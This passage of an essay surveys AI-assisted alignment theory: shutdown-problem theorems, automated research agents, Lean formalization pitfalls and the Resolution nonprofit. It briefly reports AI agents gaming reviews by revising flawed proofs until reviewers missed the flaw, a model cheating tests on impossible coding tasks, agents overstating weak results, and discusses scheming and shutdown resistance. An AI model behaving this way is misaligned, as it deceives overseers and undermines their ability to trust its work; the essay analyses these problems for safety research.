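Thorstad also changes the requirements. Thornley wants the agent never to cause its shutdown button to be pressed, but Thorstad sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages people to shut it down when it is about to cause a catastrophe. Eleven years after Soares and colleagues listed their requirements, people are still debating which ones to include.

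*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general conflict. It considers environments in which an agent can either shut itself down for a reward of zero or tamper with its reward to get a very large constant forever. No agent that maximizes a single stream of reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every such environment. A single reward might still work in a particular environment, but the result is a reason to study agents with a different structure.

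Provers are well suited to testing which assumptions an impossibility theorem needs. Six assumptions have only 64 combinations, and for each one a prover could try to show whether the conclusion still follows. Where it doesn't, the prover could look for an example of an agent that satisfies those assumptions and avoids the conclusion. Researchers would then know which assumptions they could drop to avoid the impossibility. AI systems could also produce thousands of impossibility theorems that nobody needs, for instance because one axiom already contains the conclusion. People would still have to recognize which conflicts are interesting and decide which requirement to give up.

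### Has AI built any theories yet?

Google DeepMind designed one system partly to help mathematicians find the right definitions. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a workspace where a coordinating agent discusses the question with a mathematician and agrees on goals. The agent then assigns other agents to search the literature, run calculations and attempt proofs, and AI reviewers criticize the results. The designers list theory building among the system's uses and expect mathematicians to refine their definitions as they work.

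Zheng and colleagues present three successful cases, and none of them produced a new concept. In the one that came closest, Gergely Bérczi asked about a pattern in certain coefficients. The agents computed examples and found that one of the conjectures was false for n = 1 and n = 2 but seemed to hold for larger n. They changed the statement to exclude those two cases and wrote a proof of the new version, which people were still reviewing when the paper came out. Some mathematicians had excluded the exceptions to Euler's formula in the same way, which Lakatos thought was the less useful response.

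Another user, Marc Lackenby, asked whether every finite group has a particular kind of minimal description. The agents wrote a proof, but an AI reviewer found a flaw in it. It took Lackenby's expertise to recognize a "really, really clever proof strategy" in the rejected proof, and he realized that he knew how to fill the gap.

Zheng and colleagues write that AI reviewers are good at catching missing citations and algebra mistakes, but can't yet judge a paper's depth or significance. Occasionally, agents that couldn't fix a flawed argument kept revising it until the reviewers could no longer see the flaw. If the argument is a proof, someone can write it in Lean and have the kernel check it, but there is no similar check for a claim that a definition captures the right idea.

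A small experiment in economics suggests another signal, agreement between separate runs. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, had AI systems try three ways of designing incentives for honest grading. Two of the runs, neither given the other's output, produced the same unusual formula for how one person's choices affect the accuracy of everyone else's adjusted grades. Koren takes this as a sign that the formula reflects something real about the problem. The match is weak evidence, because the same AI model produced both results and the formula may only reflect that model's tendencies. Koren stresses that the mathematics is unverified, that the most polished output had the fewest checks, and that the method doesn't establish whether a result matters to economics.

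Litt told Epoch AI that he would be impressed by an interesting new definition, a conjecture that showed taste, or the beginnings of a theory, but that he hadn't seen any of these from AI. He said that mathematicians get to know a new object by playing with examples and special cases until they know how it behaves. His example was a new kind of space that Peter Scholze is developing. An AI model could read Scholze's paper, but Litt didn't think it could get to know the space in this way without further training.

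The interview predates most of 2026's results, and its account of what AI can do is badly out of date. Litt judged the open problems AI had solved to be about as hard as easy or medium olympiad questions. He also expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to require objects and theories that didn't exist yet. The proof Alpöge found with Claude could be the first good test of that expectation, once people understand it.

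The unit-distance counterexample already seems to do well on Litt's own test of later use, if OpenAI is right about the papers that followed it. This is some evidence that AI can produce reusable ideas, although the idea here was a technique for settling an old question rather than a definition that lets mathematicians ask new ones.

Litt's argument about unevenness has held up better. He thinks mathematical ability consists of many separate abilities. Excellent mathematicians often couldn't prove each other's theorems, because they think in different ways. There are only a few leading AI models, and they resemble one another more than people do, so they could be superb in some areas and remain weak in others. Litt had bet at 3-to-1 odds that AI wouldn't be able to independently write papers good enough for a top journal by early 2030. He later decided that the outcome would be weak evidence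 of whether AI was better than people at mathematics in general. An AI system that proves theorems better than any person could therefore still be mediocre at finding definitions.

### Research with and without a score

Two studies outside mathematics show how much a clear measure of success matters. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that newer models now outperform.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried to raise the model's score on three to five benchmarks without damaging its general abilities. For all ten faults, the model trained with the best method outscored the untrained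 model on a further benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the agents had an advantage, because they could test and improve around 150 methods while the people couldn't revise theirs. In a fairer comparison, the researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups of runs did about equally well.

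In this setting, the agents didn't seem to need human taste. But people had already done the equivalent of finding the definitions when they built the benchmarks for deception and other faults. The choice of benchmarks also mattered, because the result didn't generalize when the agents optimized only one. Chen and colleagues contrast these faults with hard-to-supervise tasks, whose results people can't reliably judge as right or wrong. Finding definitions for alignment is such a task.

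Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research tasks that had no score. They took the central questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

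The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human authors. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They consulted AI reviewers dozens of times. These reviewers never accepted the papers and raised many of the objections that human reviewers made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the results were similar.

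The sample is two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the reviewers' judgments were clear.

### Is taste a separate skill?

One reading is that finding good definitions and questions takes taste that doesn't come with skill at proving. The same model that did so well when it had benchmarks to optimize did badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. Training on correct proofs gives provers little practice at judging whether a concept is worth having.

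Published mathematics may not teach it either. Litt said that mathematicians value understanding, and that papers convey it badly. Epoch AI had found that the scores of models such as Gemini on its FrontierMath problems did not correlate with how much creativity a problem was supposed to need. Litt's explanation was that a model that has memorized the literature can look up a step that a person would have to invent. If so, a high score may exaggerate the model's ability to come up with new ideas.

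Taste might instead come as AI becomes more capable in general, a possibility Litt also took seriously. He thought the biggest obstacle to AI doing good mathematical research, as with any other job, was that it couldn't work on one thing for six months. New techniques might largely be combinations of old ones, found by someone who had worked on a problem for long enough. He wasn't sure whether time was the only thing missing. He also suggested that grand theories depend on a background of patient work with examples, which AI can do in enormous quantities.

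The failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe fit this second reading better than the rejections alone suggest. The agents ignored instructions about how to spend their time, used less than half of their model budget, and stopped hours early even though their papers didn't meet their own standards. These are failures of persistence and self-management, which AI developers are working hard to fix for commercial reasons. One of the two papers scored 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark in any category.

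The second reading may well be right, since AI has quickly passed other supposed limits. But definitions proposed by AI would help alignment theorists only if they could recognize the good ones. The shutdown problem gives some reason to think they could. People found it hard to think of the examples of the coin and the arm, but once they had, anyone could see that the agent was misbehaving. An AI system that proposes definitions and searches for such examples would leave people with the easier job of judging them. This would help much less with concepts like logical counterfactuals, where people disagree about the examples themselves.

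Kirgis and colleagues' method can test AI on this skill directly. Theorists who have found a definition but not yet published it could give an AI system the informal problem they started from and judge whether its answer is as good as theirs.

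## What has happened when alignment theorists used these systems?

Only a few alignment theorists have described using AI in their own research. Their accounts are informal, and none compares the work with similar work done without AI. Other theorists may use it heavily without writing about it.

In 2026 someone asked on an online forum whether anybody was using current models for agent foundations. They assumed somebody was, because it is so easy to try, but hadn't heard of anyone. John Wentworth replied that his collaborator David Lorell tries to hand something to a language model on average at least once a day when they are working.

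Wentworth said the models work best as a better kind of search engine, turning up known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally a model combines a few such facts into a complete proof, if the idea is simple and only the technical detail is hard. He finds them almost always useless for anything novel, where they string together words that sound relevant but don't make sense together.

Claude Code, by contrast, went from contributing little to speeding up the pair's programming dramatically within a few months, before Claude Fable 5 came out. It can quickly write simple experiments, which mostly test what the pair asked for. But Wentworth says it has mediocre taste, and he wouldn't want it to write their research code unsupervised.

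Someone then asked whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol was any different. The reply was that it was too early to say, though both were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, and that testing was continuing. The person who asked had noticed no significant difference, but admitted to having become lazy about testing. The exchange does not mention GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

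Wentworth spends much of his time looking for the right definitions, so his experience fits the suspicion that AI is weakest at that stage. He also has strong reason to want the models to work. But he doesn't say which tasks they failed at, and "anything novel" could mean definitions, conjectures or hard proofs. Handing over a question during the working day is also very different from working with Claude on one problem for six weeks, as Alpöge did.

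### A theory of trust, with Claude doing the proofs

False proofs have been another obstacle. In a separate exchange, a researcher interested in tiling agents judged models worse than useless for technical alignment work because they produced good-looking answers instead of correct ones. The researcher thought they could help a lot with proofs and with formalizing ideas if they stopped making things up. Lean removes part of this problem because its kernel rejects false proofs.

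The most detailed first-hand account is *what comes with cheap math*, whose author used Lean in this way. It describes two months of "vibe research", a term the author adapts from "vibe coding", in which people let an AI system write software and don't read much of the code. The author and a collaborator, Anson Berns, talked once a week and sent each other their raw conversations with AI. They mostly used Claude Opus 4.8, and occasionally GPT-5.5 for a second opinion.

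The author wanted to know when people can justifiably trust an AI system. They started from a philosophical account of deference, which says that you defer to someone if you would rather make any decision using their opinions than your own. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of rain, and a reliable forecaster is about to announce either 90% or 10%. You would rather use the forecaster's number, whether you are deciding whether to take an umbrella or to postpone a wedding.

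The author restated this account in terms of logical induction, which served as a model of both human intellectual progress and AI systems that improve over time. Garrabrant and colleagues had already proved that a logical inductor learns to trust its own future prices. The new question was when one inductor should trust another. Once the two researchers had a criterion, Berns worked mainly on showing that particular proposals fail it, and the author on showing that some meet it.

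People chose the concern and took the definition from earlier work by philosophers, while Claude did much of the mathematics and wrote it in Lean. The weak point was checking that the Lean theorems matched the English claims. The author did this by questioning Claude, without reading the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements. The questioning exposed big gaps several times, and the author expects there are more.

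The author could not confidently say that working with AI was faster than working without it. The two are hard to compare because the work with AI put more attention on intuitions and less on the mathematics. But Opus 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point", after which the author felt able to keep going and making progress.

Much of the work came afterwards. When the post appeared, the author had spent a couple of weeks going back over the results to understand them, and expected to need at least a couple more to write a rough draft. Claude had produced potential results faster than one person could decide which were worth having, and the author calls the resulting backlog "intellectual debt".

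A reader compared this with an interview with Terence Tao about his own productivity. Tao said that his current papers would take him five times as long without AI, because they contain more code, more pictures and deeper literature searches, but that he wouldn't write them that way without AI. He said AI wouldn't save him much time on a paper like one of his from 2020, without the extras, and that he still works on the hardest part with pen and paper.

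The trust project's author lists large gaps between the model and reality that remain even if every theorem is correct. The agents follow a naive decision theory. The model leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, where announcing a prediction changes whether it comes true. It also covers only how to give an AI system the right goal, not whether the system learns that goal in training. Nobody has reviewed the results, and the author warns readers to expect some "AI slop". However, the author released the conversations, summaries and recorded meetings, so other people can examine how the work was done and continue it.

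### Theorems that credit AI

The clearest AI contribution to a published alignment theorem is probably the gap that Sol found in Critch's version of Löb's theorem, which Critch then corrected himself. Sol helped at the proof stage, long after people had settled the theorem's definitions.

Papers in neighbouring fields give a better idea of how theorists divide the work with AI. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) studies a simple learning method that takes a majority vote among three classifiers. It uses the kind of learning theory that some alignment theorists build on, and it has an unusually careful appendix on what AI did.

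The first author found the original proof without AI. GPT-5.5 Pro then checked intermediate calculations and looked for ways to simplify the argument. On 8 June 2026, the researchers gave the problem alone to the public versions of GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and neither produced a complete proof. This was an informal test with a single prompt, and stronger models have come out since.

They then gave GPT-5.5 Pro the problem with hints about the proof, removed some of the hints and tried again. If the model could still recover the main steps in some runs, they knew that the remaining outline contained the essential ideas. This led to a substantially shorter proof, which they checked and wrote up themselves. Alignment theorists could use the same method to find out which idea a long argument depends on. That might help with definitions, in the way Lakatos described, because it is easier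 to see which condition a proof needs when the proof is short.

*Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) reports on AI agents that design algorithms together with proofs about them. The agents were good at surveying the literature, combining earlier ideas and refining existing methods. They had difficulty producing new concepts, and their best results were sophisticated adaptations of known techniques. Wentworth's complaint was similar, but these researchers work in a field where the definitions are much more settled, and they found their results far more useful than he found his.

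The researchers also found that as the agents got better at producing work, checking it became the main difficulty. Some proofs might still contain gaps or not quite match the program they were supposed to be about. When a proof-like argument was wrong, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake, imitated reasoning without doing any, or learned in training to appear correct.

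### Writing the basic objects in Lean

Alignment theorists can use Lean to catch errors of this sort only if they can state their claims in it. Early in 2025, *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* urged them to write their definitions in Lean before much stronger provers arrived. Its author, an undergraduate, then spent a few weeks learning Lean and tried to start the work.

The student found that the Lean community hadn't formalized most of the necessary objects, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria. To state theorems about debate in Lean, for example, you have to define how much computation each player can do and what counts as an equilibrium. When a reader asked to see the bank of questions for provers that the post had proposed, the student replied that there wasn't one, because "the language to ask the questions doesn't exist yet".

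The student set up a code repository and a planning document, but the project quickly grew too big for one person, and the winter break ended. The student thought it "insane" that nobody was running a crash programme to do this, and offered to explain the next steps to anyone who wanted to take over.

Since then, people have written several relevant pieces of theory in Lean, mostly about learning:

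- **Training.** The developer gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, announced ArtificialTheorems, a Lean library on the foundations of machine learning. It includes a proof that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, converges under certain conditions. That proof relies on the Robbins–Siegmund theorem about random processes, which *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) also uses as its starting point.
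- **Generalization.** *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which is about translating research papers into Lean with their authors' help, cites a Lean proof of a standard bound on generalization error. Bounds of this type limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, provided that both come from the same source. It also cites Stat-Lean, a library for statistics.
- **Agreement.** The references in *Lean Pool* (2026) include a Lean version of Aumann's agreement theorem, which Ruize Chen and four co-authors completed in 2026. According to the theorem, two people who start with the same probabilities can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's current probability for some claim, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal.

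None of these is a theorem about alignment, but an alignment theorist could build on all of them. They don't cover complexity or Nash equilibria, which the student needed for questions about debate. The best example from alignment itself is still the bounded version of Löb's theorem. Logical induction doesn't seem to have a complete public version in Lean. Claude wrote Lean files for the trust project, but the author hasn't read the statements in them, so they don't yet fill this gap.

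In 2025 the student had to learn Lean and write the definitions by hand. By 2026 a researcher could have Claude write the Lean for an entire project without learning to read it. The remaining obstacle is making sure the definitions are right, and *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* notes that there is in general no automatic way to do this.

### Resolution

The largest effort to use AI for alignment theory is probably Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving co-founded. Clark (2026) reported its launch in *Import AI 461* in June 2026, under its first name, Sequent. The founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment. One founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment.

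Resolution wants reasons to expect that a superintelligent system will be safe before anyone trains it. AI companies mostly study the systems they have, and Irving doubts that what they learn will still hold once systems are smarter than the people supervising them. With a mathematical model, researchers can at least describe a much more capable system and ask whether a safety method would work on it.

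The founders also think that theory is easier to automate than experiments. Irving told 80,000 Hours host Tom Reed, in an interview recorded on 29 June 2026, that this is because AI models are better at tasks with a checkable reward, which a proof provides. Letting AI systems do research on their own safely also requires a way to tell real progress from work that only looks like progress, and Resolution claims in its launch post that for this purpose "a proof is worth a thousand experiments".

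Provers' recent record supports the first claim well. It's less clear that theory has an advantage over experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents found good ways to fix faults in small models once people had built benchmarks for those faults, so experiments can also supply a checkable reward. Resolution replies that theorists have more sources of ground truth than researchers who only try to raise a score. Lean's kernel rejects false proofs, whereas a model can do well on a benchmark for the wrong reasons. But theorists have this advantage only once somebody has stated the right theorem.

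The founders acknowledge this. They write that research also takes judgement about which theorems to prove, and that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions". They don't think AI models have as much of this judgement as the best human researchers. Irving is fairly optimistic that models will get it, because companies keep collecting training data for tasks that are harder to check. He expects these skills to lag behind the checkable ones, but not by years.

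Irving also thinks that alignment still lacks good definitions partly because so few people have looked for them. The field has concepts such as reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, but he says they have holes that concepts like the Nash equilibrium don't. When Reed asked whether a dangerous AI system would really have bad goals or would just be playing a role, Irving said he didn't know what the distinction meant.

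Irving hopes research on "personas" will help to define it. Researchers have found that if you train a model to write insecure code without disclosing it, the model may also start to praise dictators, as if its traits came in bundles. Irving would like a mathematical account of these bundles that predicts which ones survive further training. People have studied them experimentally for only a year or two, and he says nobody has written a solid theory yet.

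Resolution plans to have people provide the judgement while AI systems do many proofs and experiments. Theory and experiment would each catch mistakes the other misses. The founders expect all their theories to be simplified, so they would want to test even a formally proved result by experiment. Much of the work sounds ordinary, such as having one company's model check the work of another's. The founders expect the work to look more like programming with an AI assistant than like OpenAI's autonomous runs on Erdős problems, with people and machines gradually building something large together. They also plan to record how their experts make decisions, so that models can learn from them.

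Irving's own research shows how experiments can help theorists. At OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, who had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the problem. Whenever a dishonest debater found a trick that worked, Barnes changed the rules to stop it. Eventually the debaters began making arguments so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, and she couldn't stop this. Irving says this obfuscated arguments problem was easy to describe mathematically once people had seen it happen. The definition followed quickly, and the theorem about prover-estimator debate came years later. AI could speed up the experiments and proofs in this kind of research, but Barnes first had to notice that something was wrong.

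Money should limit Resolution less than it limits most theorists. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. The founders argue that being a large organization will also help them get access to the strongest models, because AI companies may share unreleased systems only with organizations that have very good security.

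Neither of Resolution's announcements reports research results. The founders say they are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems involved aren't trying to deceive anyone. They would also consider it useful to find evidence that alignment is harder than people hope. One reason they gave for staying independent of the AI companies is that they "might need to yell" if they find only obstacles.

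## What does a machine-checked proof leave for people to check?

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, people don't have to check its steps. They still have to check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant, and whether its assumptions hold for real AI systems. For some purposes, they also need to understand why the result is true. Before anyone relies on an AI system, someone has to decide whether the separate results together justify doing so.

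### Does the statement say what its author meant?

Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, point out that Lean can't confirm that a formal theorem states the same result as the original, or that the formal proof follows the original reasoning, so a judge has to check both.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI systems mistranslate a theorem's statement in *SHADOWBENCH*. They collected 178 theorems, from postgraduate to research level, and had the systems translate each theorem and its proof into Lean. For each theorem they prepared "shadows", simpler theorems that are together equivalent to the original. For example, if the original theorem is that A implies both B and C, one shadow is that A implies B and another is that A implies C. A correct translation must imply every shadow, and the shadows together must imply the translation.

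The best system was Claude Code, running Opus 4.8 with extra tools for searching and compiling. Lean accepted its translations of 110 theorems (61.8%), but only 20 (11.2%) also passed the shadow test. Another 20 were too weak, because they left out a conclusion or added an assumption, and 5 were too strong. The other 65 failed in both directions. On the 13 research-level theorems, Lean accepted four translations, one of which was right.

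The test seems reliable. On output from six other setups, its results matched two mathematicians' judgments 98.8% of the time, and it never passed a translation that they had rejected. The extra tools raised the share of code that Lean accepted by 41.6 percentage points, but the share that was translated correctly by only 8.4. Feedback from Lean helps an agent much more with getting code to compile than with translating correctly.

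These figures may understate what current AI can do. Han and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra. On a set of shorter undergraduate theorems, the gap between accepted and correct translations averaged only about two points. On a different benchmark, Jana and colleagues report that Claude Code got 41.9% of statements right on its own and 79.8% with their tools. But the shadow test works only because experts had already settled how to state each theorem in Lean, and nobody has done that for most of alignment theory.

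### A theorem about agents that can't exist

A statement can also look right and be empty. Suppose a theorist asks an AI system to prove that safe agents avoid catastrophes, and gets this:

```lean
theorem safe_agents_avoid_catastrophe
    (Action : Type) (harmful catastrophic : Action → Prop)
    (agent : Action → Action)
    (obeys : ∀ a, agent a = a)
    (harmless : ∀ a, ¬ harmful (agent a))
    (danger : ∃ a, harmful a) :
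    ∀ a, ¬ catastrophic (agent a) := by
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := danger
  have h := harmless b
  rw [obeys b] at h
  exact absurd hb h
```

Here `agent` is a function from the action someone requests to the action the agent performs. The theorem assumes that the agent always does what people ask (`obeys`), that it never does anything harmful (`harmless`) and that at least one action is harmful (`danger`). It concludes that the agent never does anything catastrophic. Each assumption sounds reasonable, the proof is valid, and the command that lists axioms shows nothing unusual.

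But no such agent exists. If someone requests a harmful action, the agent must perform it to satisfy `obeys` and must not perform it to satisfy `harmless`. A contradiction implies everything, so the same four lines of proof, which never mention `catastrophic`, would also show that the agent *always* causes a catastrophe.

A careful reader would notice the conflict here, but in a large project the conflicting assumptions could be in different files, hidden inside dozens of definitions. The five requirements for an agent that accepts shutdown are a real example. In some classes of environment, no agent that maximizes a single reward can always meet all five, so anyone who assumed such an agent exists could prove anything about it.

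The usual defence is a sanity-check lemma, an easy extra theorem that should be true if the statement is right. Here, the lemma would state that at least one agent meets all the assumptions. The attempt to prove it would fail and expose the problem. A prover can also try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone.

The theorist might then require the agent to obey only harmless requests. An agent that waits when it receives a harmful request now meets all the assumptions, as long as waiting is harmless. But the conclusion no longer follows, because the theorist hasn't assumed that catastrophic actions are harmful. Once the theorist adds that assumption, the theorem is true and almost trivial.

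Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, mentions a project whose members discovered halfway through that a statement Lean had accepted was not the theorem they meant to prove. This happened because Lean's functions return placeholder values where they would otherwise be undefined.

Division by zero, for instance, gives zero in Lean. The chance that an agent resists shutdown, given that someone presses the button, is usually defined as the probability of a press followed by resistance, divided by the probability of a press. For an agent that makes sure nobody can ever press the button, this is zero divided by zero, which Lean evaluates as zero, so the agent would count as perfectly cooperative.

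### When the proof changes in translation

Even if the formal theorem is right, its proof may differ from the one on paper. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses the term "silent correction" for a translation that turns an invalid step into a true statement. Jana and colleagues report that silent correction was pervasive in the benchmark's tests. A faithful translation must also do more than keep valid steps valid and invalid steps invalid. A program could meet that requirement by writing 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one, which would lose nearly all the content.

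*LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, gives some idea of how often translation errors occur. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, so that the dimensions didn't match. The statement would not compile with the slip, so the software revised it until the slip was gone.

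In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, for example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true, but the Lean proof is not evidence for the argument Astra was asked to translate.

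OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has mismatches between the paper and the Lean code that are much harder to find. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed them only after two weeks of detailed checking. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in Lean needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper and the code also bound the effect of pressure with different inequalities, which they derive by different arguments.

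The Lean code supports the final theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the paper's own proof still needs ordinary peer review. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch between the paper and the Lean code. According to Hindustan Times, the company says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That difference would not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who uses the paper's lemma elsewhere is relying on a version that the Lean code does not prove.

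Mismatches like these arise naturally when an AI system does the translation, because it revises its Lean until the kernel accepts the code, and nothing in that process favours staying close to the original. If the original is wrong, the system can only succeed by finding a different proof.

Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to check the second translation. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will halt, which no algorithm can do. This is a worst-case result, and the ShadowBench figures are a better guide to ordinary texts.

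A more promising remedy is to translate the proof in small pieces. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a method, tried on Euclid's geometry, that splits a written proof into segments and formalizes each one. If the argument has a gap, the attempt fails there, and automatic search doesn't hide the gap by finding a different proof of the whole theorem.

Collas recommends asking who wrote the formal statement and whether it was settled before the AI system started. If one system produced both the statement and the proof, the machine check mostly shows that the two are consistent with each other. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes Collas's test easily because experts had already vetted Mathlib's version of the statement.

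Alignment theorists could get some of the same protection by having two people, or two different AI models, independently write the statement in Lean from the same informal description. A prover would try to show that the two versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the description was ambiguous or somebody misread it. Equivalence is weaker evidence that the statement is right, especially when both versions came from AI models, which may misread a sentence in the same way. A shared library would help more in the long run, because people who use a definition in many proofs have many chances to notice that it is wrong.

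### Do the assumptions hold for real systems?

Even a faithful theorem with consistent assumptions applies to a real AI system only if the system satisfies those assumptions. The theorem about prover-estimator debate, for example, assumes that the human judge gets the smallest questions right and that arguments are stable. The arithmetic can also differ, because Lean's real numbers are exact while a neural network rounds its results.

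Researchers can test some assumptions directly. For debate, they could take arguments about questions whose answers they know, put errors into the subclaims at random, and measure how often the conclusion changes. They can also test the theorem's predictions. A checked proof makes a failed prediction more informative because it rules out a mistake in the derivation. Either the system violates one of the assumptions or the experiment measured the wrong thing. Researchers learn less from a successful prediction, because it might have come true for some other reason.

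Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that researchers study proxies because the most dangerous behaviour is unsafe to test directly. For example, they test whether a model answers honestly in an evaluation, or whether a fix works on a weaker model. Someone then has to judge how much the proxy reveals about the system they care about. A theorem about a simplified model is also a proxy, and proving it in Lean doesn't make it more informative about the real system.

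Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying out supervision methods on questions that an expert can answer and a non-expert can't. Researchers could measure whether a method helps the non-expert reach the right answer, before they rely on it for questions that have no experts.

### When is a certificate enough?

Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, argues that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are a "residue" of the work. On this view, a proof that nobody can follow lacks most of its value, even if the statement is right and the assumptions hold. AI is making theorems and proofs very easy to produce, but understanding them still takes a lot of work, because people have to rebuild that understanding in their own minds by reading, rewriting and teaching.

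NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had gained very little from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano said the paper was "not written for humans", but he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

For other purposes, it is enough to know that a proof passed its checks. Theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, for example, no longer needed that assumption once the hypothesis had a checked proof, whether or not anybody understood it. Breitner's proof that a checker can't accept a false theorem is also useful to people who never read it.

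Engineers could use a safety proof of the kind Dalrymple wants without understanding the proof itself, but they would have to understand the model of the world and the specification. ARC goes further and hopes for explanations of neural networks that a computer could use even if no person could follow them.

Understanding a proof matters more when its assumptions are only roughly true, as they nearly always will be for a real system. Someone then has to find out where the proof uses each assumption and how badly the conclusion fails if that assumption is slightly false. Understanding also matters while people are still choosing the definitions. Learning only that Cauchy's theorem was false would not have led Seidel to the missing condition. Researchers in agent foundations are mostly still choosing definitions, so they need results they can learn from more than they need certificates of correctness.

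Collas thinks AI doesn't have to make understanding worse. A student can use it to spend an afternoon testing an intuition that might once have taken months to test, and can find out early that a question was the wrong one. The danger is that results arrive faster than people can absorb them. Collas cites the mathematician William Thurston, who proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that within a couple of years people were advising each other to stay out of the subject, though Thurston thought there was plenty left to discover. Alignment theory has far fewer people to absorb results than mathematics does, and the trust project already had a backlog after two months of work with Claude.

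### Do many results add up to a safety judgement?

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to align their successors. At each step, people and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could look convincing and be badly wrong even if none of the agents is scheming.

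The assessment depends on hard-to-supervise tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies and how to combine evidence. People make systematic errors on such tasks too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. The delay was tolerable in physics, but in alignment the correction might come only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

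Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why errors would be harder to catch in research by AI than in research by people. Formal proof helps with each to a different extent.

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the errors that survive training tend to be those that reviewers miss. Lean removes this problem for proofs, but it remains for everything else that people have to judge. A system could still learn to write definitions that look right but are wrong.

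AI agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming might name the file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test to the model. The kernel rejects strange errors in a proof as readily as familiar ones, but strange errors can still get through in a definition or in the experiment that tests an assumption.

Formal proof helps most with the worry that a solution to alignment may rest on arguments no person can follow. People could judge the two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis without reading 17 million lines of proof. This stops working if an AI system also invents the concepts, because people can't judge a statement if they can't understand its definitions.

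The last reason is correlated error, which formal proof does the least to address. If ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion when their errors are independent, but at least 10% when they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. AI agents with the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions without anyone noticing. Ten theorems that use the same flawed definition of scheming could all have valid proofs, yet all ten would mislead people.

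The paper's longer version of the argument adds that the volume of research leaves reviewers less time for each result. Lean can check any number of proofs, but people would still have to read the theorem statements.

The argument is qualitative, and its evidence from current models concerns errors that people can mostly catch. For example, when Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Nobody has measured how many errors would escape a serious effort to find them. AI reviewers might catch many errors that people miss, although reviewers built on the same model could miss the same errors.

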